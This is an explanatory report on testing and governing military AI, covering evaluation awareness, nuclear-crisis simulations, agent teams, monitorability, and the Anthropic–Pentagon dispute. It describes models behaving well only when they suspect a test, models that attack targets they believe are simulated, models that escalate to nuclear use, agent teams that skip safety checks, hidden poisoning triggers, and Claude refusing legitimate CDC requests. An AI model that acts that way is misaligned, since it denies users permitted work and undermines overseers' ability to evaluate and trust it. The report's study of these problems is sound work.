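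A model that thinks it is being tested might behave well because it expects a grader to be watching, or recklessly because it thinks its actions will have no consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that in AISI's incident, as in Anthropic's, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its real targets were simulated. In later experiments, it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model's stated belief that it is being tested is therefore a weak reason to dismiss bad behaviour in a trial, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as evidence of a real fault.

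Good behaviour in a trial is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves well whenever it considers that it may be in a test, and that it considers this in 96 per cent of 300 clean trials. Only the other 12 trials then show how it behaves when the possibility does not occur to it, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions rises from 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Nobody has shown that any model is this consistent. But one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In tests by UK AISI, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted. UK AISI called the result encouraging, but could not rule out that the models had behaved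 well because they recognised the test.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), AISI researchers built a test environment whose records none of the models they tried could reliably tell from records of real use. Newer models are better at spotting tests, so testers will have to repeat the check for each one. Li and colleagues found that a detail as small as which model had written the answers affected how genuine records of real use looked to the models. Records with answers from Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most genuine.

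### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Even a realistic trial shows only the behaviour that its scenario brings out. Simulations let researchers try situations they could never stage, such as nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair and one for each model against itself.

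In each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale that ended at 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Each turn also had a small chance that an "accident" would replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one, without the opponent knowing it was an accident.

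At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached the three highest levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
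| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, although it looks the most dangerous in the last column. It reached that level twice, both times because the accident rule had escalated a lesser but still extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. In one, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack as the deadline approached. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have judged the model cautious. The reversal is a reasonable example of emergent behaviour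 because nobody designed it, although Payne suspects that the restraint came from training models to please human raters.

The study is weak evidence of what any model would do in a real crisis. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. The prompts gave the leaders personalities, and one included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, which encourages boldness. There were no human players for comparison, and the models may have treated the simulated crisis as a game. The sample is also small. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out war in 13 games, but by the same reasoning as for the missile trials, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results matter more for models that advise people,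 since a model that is restrained in an exercise without time pressure may recommend something quite different as a deadline approaches.

### Agents that check less in groups

A military might also test one AI agent and then field a team of them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so they had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

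In one version, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Single agents did 24 points better than teams on average across the models, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers statistically accounted for those three behaviours.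 Each agent had mostly done its own part as instructed. The officer on the USS Vincennes who passed on a false report without checking his own display made a similar mistake.

Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. An armed force could copy this arrangement, but it would still have to test the agents together.

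It would also have to repeat the test for each new model. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team would do on another. The research covered only Claude models and civilian work, and another Claude model checked the transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well in the news task.

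### How warheads are certified without exploding them

A government can trust a device without a full test, as the United States does with its nuclear weapons. It stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after 1,054 tests. Since then, its weapons laboratories have taken some warheads apart each year to look for signs of ageing. They also test components separately, including plutonium in experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, and run computer simulations that they check against records of the old explosions. The laboratory directors then report on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

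Weapons scientists express part of their confidence as a ratio,

M / U

where *M* is the margin between a component's expected performance and the minimum it needs, and *U* is the uncertainty in that margin. If the first stage of a warhead should release 20 per cent more energy than it takes to set off the second, and the uncertainty is 5 percentage points, the ratio is 4. A ratio close to 1 would be a reason to worry.

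AI developers cannot calculate such a ratio for most of the behaviour that matters, because they lack the kind of theory that let Bethe rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. The nuclear weapons laboratories can also check their simulations against more than a thousand full tests, whereas armed forces have little experience of AI in war.

In other respects AI is easier to test. A stored copy of a model does not age as plutonium does. Testers can also run thousands of copies at once, so even three million trials may be feasible for software that works in a simulator. It is harder to show that a simulated trial resembles the battlefield and that the model does not behave differently in simulation.

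### Testing that continues after fielding

If trials before fielding cannot show how an AI system will behave, an armed force can keep testing it throughout its life. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, thought the department was "not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The department has since issued guidance, which will help only if the services have the staff and facilities to follow it. This includes the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which addresses the particular difficulties of testing AI during development.

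Some of this testing has to start earlier than it does for most weapons. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the outcome because it is trying to become such an evaluator. But its point about timing is sound, since a military that sees only the delivered version cannot learn what went wrong during development.

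Armed forces can also limit a system to the conditions in which they have tested it. Test pilots fly a new aircraft a little faster or higher each time, and ordinary pilots then stay within the limits the test pilots have established. A commander could similarly allow a target-recognition program to work only over open sea in daylight, and extend its use as results come in. This works well for limits people can measure, such as altitude or visibility. It is harder with a language model, because nobody has an instrument that shows when a question differs too much from those in the tests.

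A new system can also run alongside human staff for a while, using real information but without anyone acting on its answers. Because the information is real, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. After fielding, weekly spot checks can add to the evidence. At 60 randomly chosen reports a week, five weeks without a serious error would give the same 300 clean trials, this time from actual use, as long as the model and its work had not changed.

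Armed forces would need automated monitors for agents that act too quickly for people to check, but such monitors may be getting less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitors can still stop many harmful actions, but an armed force would have to retest them whenever it changed the model being monitored.

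Even with better monitors, peacetime checks would be a poor guide to how AI will behave in war. A system that produces five weeks of clean reports on routine shipping may still fail in the first week of a war, when the enemy is trying to deceive it and analysts have less time to check its work. Commanders could treat the start of a war as a new trial, with tighter limits on the system and more checking until they have results, but that is when they will most want AI's speed.

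## Who decides how AI is used? The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 after the two failed to agree on who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic said it knew from training and testing Claude that the model was not ready for some uses. The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not suppliers, decide how American forces fight. Both sides and commentators relied on comparisons with older technologies and the people who make or use them.

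### From a contract to an ultimatum

Most of the public detail about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the resulting cases, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than it gave the public, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human in the loop.

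In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept *all lawful uses*, a contract term that lets the department use a company's model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy required the term in the department's AI contracts.

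Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained them in a public statement quoted in Ben Thompson's Stratechery article *Anthropic and Alignment*. Amodei wrote that frontier models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because the law had not kept up. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of such records into a picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed all lawful uses would allow this. His objection to autonomous weapons might no longer apply if models improved, but better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

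Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of sensitive military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

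Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. He also barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. That evening OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified work. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of the Maven targeting system.

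The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had applied the label under two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and Anthropic challenged each use of the label in a different court. Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label's use under the other law by two votes to one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

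| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A procurement law first passed in 2010 | A supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Chance to respond | None before the government acted | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

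The courts disagreed partly because they considered different laws. The law before Lin defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. The courts also interpreted the same events differently, as the table's last two rows show.

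Neither ruling forces the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin wrote that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond switching. By the end of that case, the government's lawyers had conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of the technology was up to the president and the defence secretary.

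The Washington ruling may be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

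The government also kept working with Anthropic after calling it a risk. In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed collaborating on Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that using Mythos to look for software flaws is less risky than relying on Claude during combat, but Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the collaboration.

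### The arms-supplier comparison

Many people who side with the Pentagon compare AI to weapons. A company that sells the military an aircraft or a missile has no say in where it flies or what it hits, so they argue that a company that sells AI should have no say in how it is used. One of them is Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. In a post that Thompson quotes, he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He also thought Anthropic's limits were too vague to apply, because people would have to agree on what counts as autonomous and on whether protecting a ship that is taking part in an attack is defensive.

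The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief that supported the government in the Washington case. In its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

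This argument is strong, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Suppliers' limits could also be hard to follow. If a headquarters used five models with five sets of terms, its staff might need legal advice on which model they could use for each report. However, the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two limits from the start and worked within them for about two years. The Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms after Claude had become part of its systems.

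Aircraft makers do set some limits. A flight manual gives the maximum speed and load the aircraft can withstand, which the manufacturer knows from designing and testing it. Amodei claimed similar knowledge. In a January email to Michael, he wrote that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", and did not question the department's expertise in running operations. But an air force can ignore the manual in an emergency and accept the risk, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses by contract. The comparison therefore supports warnings from a supplier more than it supports prohibitions. Anthropic could reply that pilots who exceed the limits mostly endanger themselves, while an unreliable autonomous weapon endangers civilians who never agreed to the risk.

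A model's uses also keep changing after the sale, whereas both sides to a missile contract know what the missile is for. If the Pentagon buys a model to summarise reports, it could later connect the model to a drone without buying anything new, and under an all-lawful-uses contract the supplier would have no further chance to object. The Pentagon could test the model for its new job, but the contract term doesn't require it to. Changing uses are a problem for Anthropic's position too, because they make it harder to write sensible limits in advance, as Luckey's questions suggest.

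The comparison also assumes that the buyer decides everything once the product arrives. But developers train models to refuse some requests, so a supplier that agrees not to object to any lawful use may still deliver a model that refuses a lawful task. The officials who drew up the case against Anthropic had a similar worry.

### Refusal as a defect or a safeguard

On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify the label. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. The Pentagon would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

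Part of his evidence was a conversation about the January capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to a Semafor report that Thompson quotes, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with an executive at Palantir, through which the government was using Claude. The Palantir executive thought that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but he did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

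The fear of a remote shutdown proved unfounded. Anthropic gave the US District Court for the Northern District of California evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see what users typed. Its two limits existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcement. An installed model does not change, so Michael was wrong to suggest that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. Michael had apparently been thinking of ordinary software, which a vendor can often change remotely.

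The government did not dispute this evidence. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" future versions before delivery. Lin replied that the Pentagon tested every version on the kinds of task it planned to use it for, and had offered no evidence that such testing would miss tampering. The Pentagon could have made a stronger technical case, because tests on ordinary tasks would probably miss a hidden trigger like the yellow square on a tank. But any supplier could plant such a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models. Its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

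Claude had refused some government requests for reasons other than sabotage. In 2025 it turned down prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version rather than the one Anthropic makes for government. A public health agency may need answers about dangerous germs that a model for the general public should not give. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers on a fix, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency had suspected malice. Katsas gave such episodes more weight, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

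To Michael, a refusal in the middle of an operation would be a dangerous defect. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests as a safeguard against harm. Both views can be true of the same model. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests, ten of which the model should refuse. If it refuses nine of those, and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest, its users will see about 100 wrong refusals and nine correct ones. They will reasonably see refusal as a fault, even though one of the nine correct ones might have prevented a disaster.

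Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so armies do not treat every refusal as a defect. Amodei compared AI with soldiers when he wrote that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops. Under a contract for all lawful uses, a model could still refuse unlawful requests. This is difficult in practice because the model has to tell lawful requests from unlawful ones, often with less information than a soldier would have. Before an operation, the Pentagon could measure how often the model refuses lawful requests and how often it complies with unlawful ones, and make sure that staff have another way to do any urgent task.

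Claude's unpredictability has also been used to support both sides. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that this could justify excluding Anthropic. Amodei had used much the same fact to argue that nobody should yet put a frontier model in charge of a weapon. If unpredictability is a reason not to trust Claude in military systems, it is also a reason for caution about the rival models that replace it. The Pentagon can answer, without contradicting itself, that it wants the right to decide when a model is ready and has not said that any model is ready now.

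### The call about a nuclear missile

The best-known illustration of the Pentagon's fears is a conversation that a defence official described to The Washington Post in February. The official said Michael had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile flying towards the United States. According to the official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic said this account was false and that it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

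Michael gave a related account in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. His March memo had described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage limits. An offer to make exceptions would have loosened the limits, but an exception that required a phone call would be useless if a missile were minutes away.

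If Claude were already running on the Pentagon's systems, officers could use it while the missile was in flight without calling anyone, and argue about the contract afterwards. The hypothetical wrongly assumes that Anthropic could give or withhold permission at that point. If the model itself refused to help, calling Anthropic would not solve the problem in time, because the company would have to train and deliver a new version. Preparing for such a crisis means testing the model beforehand on the exact task, including whether it refuses.

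The scenario also assumes that a general-purpose language model would be a good tool for the job. The military already has specialised software for tracking and intercepting missiles, and Claude might at most help people interpret the warnings. Defensive uses can be dangerous too. The Patriot computer that classified a British Tornado jet as a missile in 2003 was being used to defend troops, and a reliability limit that exempted every defensive system would not cover accidents of this kind.

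### Thompson's argument from nuclear weapons

Thompson accepts Luckey's point about democracy but makes a harsher argument of his own, which does not depend on it. He begins with a remark Amodei made in January, that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and asks what would follow if people took it literally. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Law between countries works only if somebody can enforce it, so in the end the powerful decide.
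2. Nuclear weapons change who is powerful. The United States can bomb Iran, but it cannot safely bomb North Korea.
3. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, a company that controls the best AI will have power that could rival the American military's.
4. No state will let a private company with that much power set terms for its armed forces.
5. Anthropic must therefore leave decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

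Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he grants that today's models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the military. His argument is about where Amodei says AI is heading. There is a tension in Anthropic's position, because a company that warns its technology could transform the balance of power should expect governments to want control of it.

The argument depends on AI being like nuclear weapons in the relevant way, which many experts dispute. Amodei's remark was about the danger of supplying a rival, and a comparison that works for exports may not work for ownership. Nobody could have bought an atomic bomb from another company in 1945. In 2026 the Pentagon had a replacement supplier within hours of rejecting Anthropic, and Hegseth had boasted that it had many others to choose from. As long as several companies sell comparable models, one company's refusal delays the military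 and costs it money but does not give that company power over it. The argument would be stronger if one developer pulled far ahead of the rest.

Thompson also overstates what Anthropic asked for when he says it insisted on "controlling the U.S. military". Anthropic wanted two exceptions in a contract, had no technical way to enforce them, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

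Even if AI were like nuclear weapons, the history of nuclear control would not support what Hegseth did. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress put nuclear materials and weapons production under a civilian commission, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to run reactors under licence. Congress debated and published these rules, which applied to every company. Hegseth, by contrast, announced a penalty for one company on social media, and the government later conceded that part of the penalty had no legal basis. The Washington judges did find that Congress had given him the power to exclude Anthropic from military systems, so the legal part of this argument partly depends on whether the full court agrees. But the power to exclude a risky supplier is much narrower than the power to decide who may control a technology as important as the bomb. Thompson himself wants Congress to pass new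 laws on AI surveillance, and Amodei, who complains that the law is outdated, seems to want the same.

In his fourth and fifth steps, Thompson predicts what states will do, but this does not show that they should do it. Governments at war have often jailed their critics, and someone could have predicted this without defending it. To justify state control, Thompson needs the democratic argument he set aside, that people who use force in a country's name should answer to its voters. That argument does not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons, and it would apply equally to a company that supplied the army's boots. It also applies to the courts and Congress, which limit what a president may do to a supplier that refuses.

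By November 2026 neither of Thompson's two options had happened. Anthropic had not accepted all lawful uses or lost its chief executive, and the government was fighting it in court after months of talks about using its newest model. Thompson could reply that AI is not yet powerful enough to make the choice so stark. If so, Congress still has time to decide which military uses of AI need its permission before a supplier or a defence secretary settles the question in a contract.

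## How the comparisons entered procurement and safety rules

Since 2012, Congress, the White House and the Pentagon have written many rules for military AI, and several resemble older rules for missiles, nuclear weapons or computer networks. Officials may have written them that way because they thought of AI as a new version of the older technology. They may also have faced a similar problem, or reused the structure of existing rules because it was quicker.

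### Tracing a comparison's influence

Three kinds of evidence would suggest that a comparison shaped a rule: the rule uses the older technology's vocabulary, its drafters mentioned that technology, or the rule appeared when the comparison was prominent and other causes were absent.

Vocabulary alone is weak evidence that a military comparison shaped a rule. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy includes a simulation project called "Ender's Foundry", apparently after the novel *Ender's Game*, but the name doesn't show that the novel influenced policy. A requirement that suits a missile but makes little sense for a trained model is stronger evidence. It was probably written for missiles first, whereas a requirement that suits both could have been written for AI independently.

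Every case also has rival explanations. Competition with China could make officials hurry even if they never thought about the Cold War. Offices tend to favour rules that expand their own role. Companies and campaigners also lobby. In June 2026, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the armed services committees to give people the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons, citing recent remarks by Vice President J.D. Vance.

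### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once it is activated. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets an operator has chosen. The operator can do this by choosing a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by specifying "any tank of this model."

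Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials at two points:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They check that it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will break off an attack, or ask its operator, if it cannot stay within the time and area the commander intended.
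2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers now look at test results, operator training, procedures for switching the weapon off, and a legal review.

A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this loophole and cited a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. The review is the strictest part of the directive, which had by then been in force for at least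 six years.

The exemption for defensive weapons makes military sense, because such weapons may have only seconds to fire. In February 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked how a person could react in time to a drone swarm, or to a hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026). But the exemption would normally also cover a supervised Patriot battery guarding a base, and Patriot's mistakes in 2003 are among the best reasons to review automated weapons closely. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests.

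#### Emergent behaviour and older software

Those tests must be realistic and must include adaptive enemies and "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already contained that phrase, so people who treated AI as a weapon had recognized the problem by then. It attributed such behaviour to "the effects of complex operational environments". That description fits the Patriot radars that, when placed close together, produced tracks of missiles that did not exist. The 2023 version omits the cause, so it can also cover behaviour that arises from training.

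Neither version explains how to analyse behaviour that nobody anticipated. In February 2025, the Department of Defense published a guidebook on testing AI that recommends studying emergent behaviour during development, when design changes are still cheap. A second guidebook, finished in September (Department of Defense, 2025), covers autonomous systems and lists the directive among the policies that testers must know.

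The directive deals with goal misspecification only indirectly. It defines a failure as any inability to perform "as intended or designed". Its examples include coding errors, jamming and human error, but not a poor measure of success in training. It defines an *unintended engagement* broadly enough to cover any attack on something the commander did not mean to attack. The target-spotting program with the badly chosen penalty would therefore count as a failure if a weapon acted on its flags and hit the wrong vehicle. But the directive doesn't require anyone to ask beforehand what the developers rewarded.

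Some of the testing requirements fit trained models badly. One concerns the *state transition matrix*, which describes how a system can pass from one operating state to another. Examining this makes sense for a Patriot missile battery, which fired by mistake in 2003 when it went from standby to ready in automatic mode. Engineers can list such combinations of state and mode and test each one. This method doesn't work for an image classifier, because it may recognise one farmer and mistake the next for a soldier without changing its operating state.

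Testers must also confirm that the software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A quick correction is useful, but retraining a model may fix a fault only in situations like the new examples. Both requirements suggest that the drafters took their testing methods from older weapons software, and they are the best textual evidence that experience with one technology shaped a rule for another.

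Scharre, who comments on the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), led the group that wrote the 2012 version. Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that handled the revision. Both men were writing about weapons that used software. They have compared AI in general with technologies such as electricity, so they probably did not think that all AI was a kind of weapon.

Consistent with that, the directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies covered cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them to the directive. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship would also have fallen outside the directive.

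An administrative deadline explains the date of the revision better than any analogy does. The 2012 version was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless renewed, and the new one appeared two months later. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists the requirement to reissue directives on time among the reasons for the update. Breaking Defense (2023) found that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but without major new limits on autonomous weapons.

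Two smaller changes in wording relate to control. In 2012 the Pentagon promised that its measures would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, and in 2023 it promised only "sufficient confidence", which is more realistic. In 2012 it also warned in several places about "loss of control of the system", only sometimes adding "to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text refers instead to unauthorised parties interfering with the system. A reader of the 2012 version could take "loss of control" to include a machine exceeding its limits without outside interference, but the 2023 wording doesn't allow that reading. The drafters may have made this change only to keep the language consistent.

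#### The principle that AI be "governable"

The revised directive incorporates five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to all the department's AI, including systems unrelated to weapons. To be governable, a system must perform its intended function, be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and let people deactivate it if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

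This comes closer to addressing both goal misspecification and emergent behaviour than most of the later rules, and it does not obviously derive from a military comparison. An advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt proposed the principles in 2019. Their weakness is that they specify no test. The directive tells officials to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements", which is hard for a phrase such as "unintended consequences".

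The principle of reliability suits a missile better than a chatbot. It calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them, but testers can't list all of a chatbot's uses in advance. By February 2026, two months after its launch, the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users, who were doing research, building spreadsheets and writing job descriptions.

### Nuclear launch and access to models

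The clearest rule about AI and nuclear weapons is the United States' commitment, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Nuclear specialists had pressed for such a rule. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes a November 2020 meeting between arms control experts and representatives of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The experts feared that if both sides relied on AI, a battle could move too fast for people to understand and could lead to the early and unintended use of nuclear weapons. They wanted human control of every nuclear decision, automated "tripwires" to block unapproved escalation, and talks with Russia and China. Klare reports that the commission adopted all of this in some form. The Arms Control Association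 organised the meeting and published his article in its magazine, so he may have overstated the association's influence, but his account connects specific advice with a later recommendation.

Even so, officials were deciding how to use AI inside the system that controls nuclear weapons, not treating AI as a nuclear weapon itself. The rule also leaves a gap that the ship incident exposed, because a president could personally make the decision based on an incorrect AI-written summary. The word "informing" suggests that the drafters had considered this, but having a person approve the summary would not be enough to close the gap.

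The rule's status became less clear in 2026. The guidance that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 prohibited using AI to remove people from nuclear decisions. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026. The public text of his replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though he also ordered a classified annex. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would write into law a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons without appropriate human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

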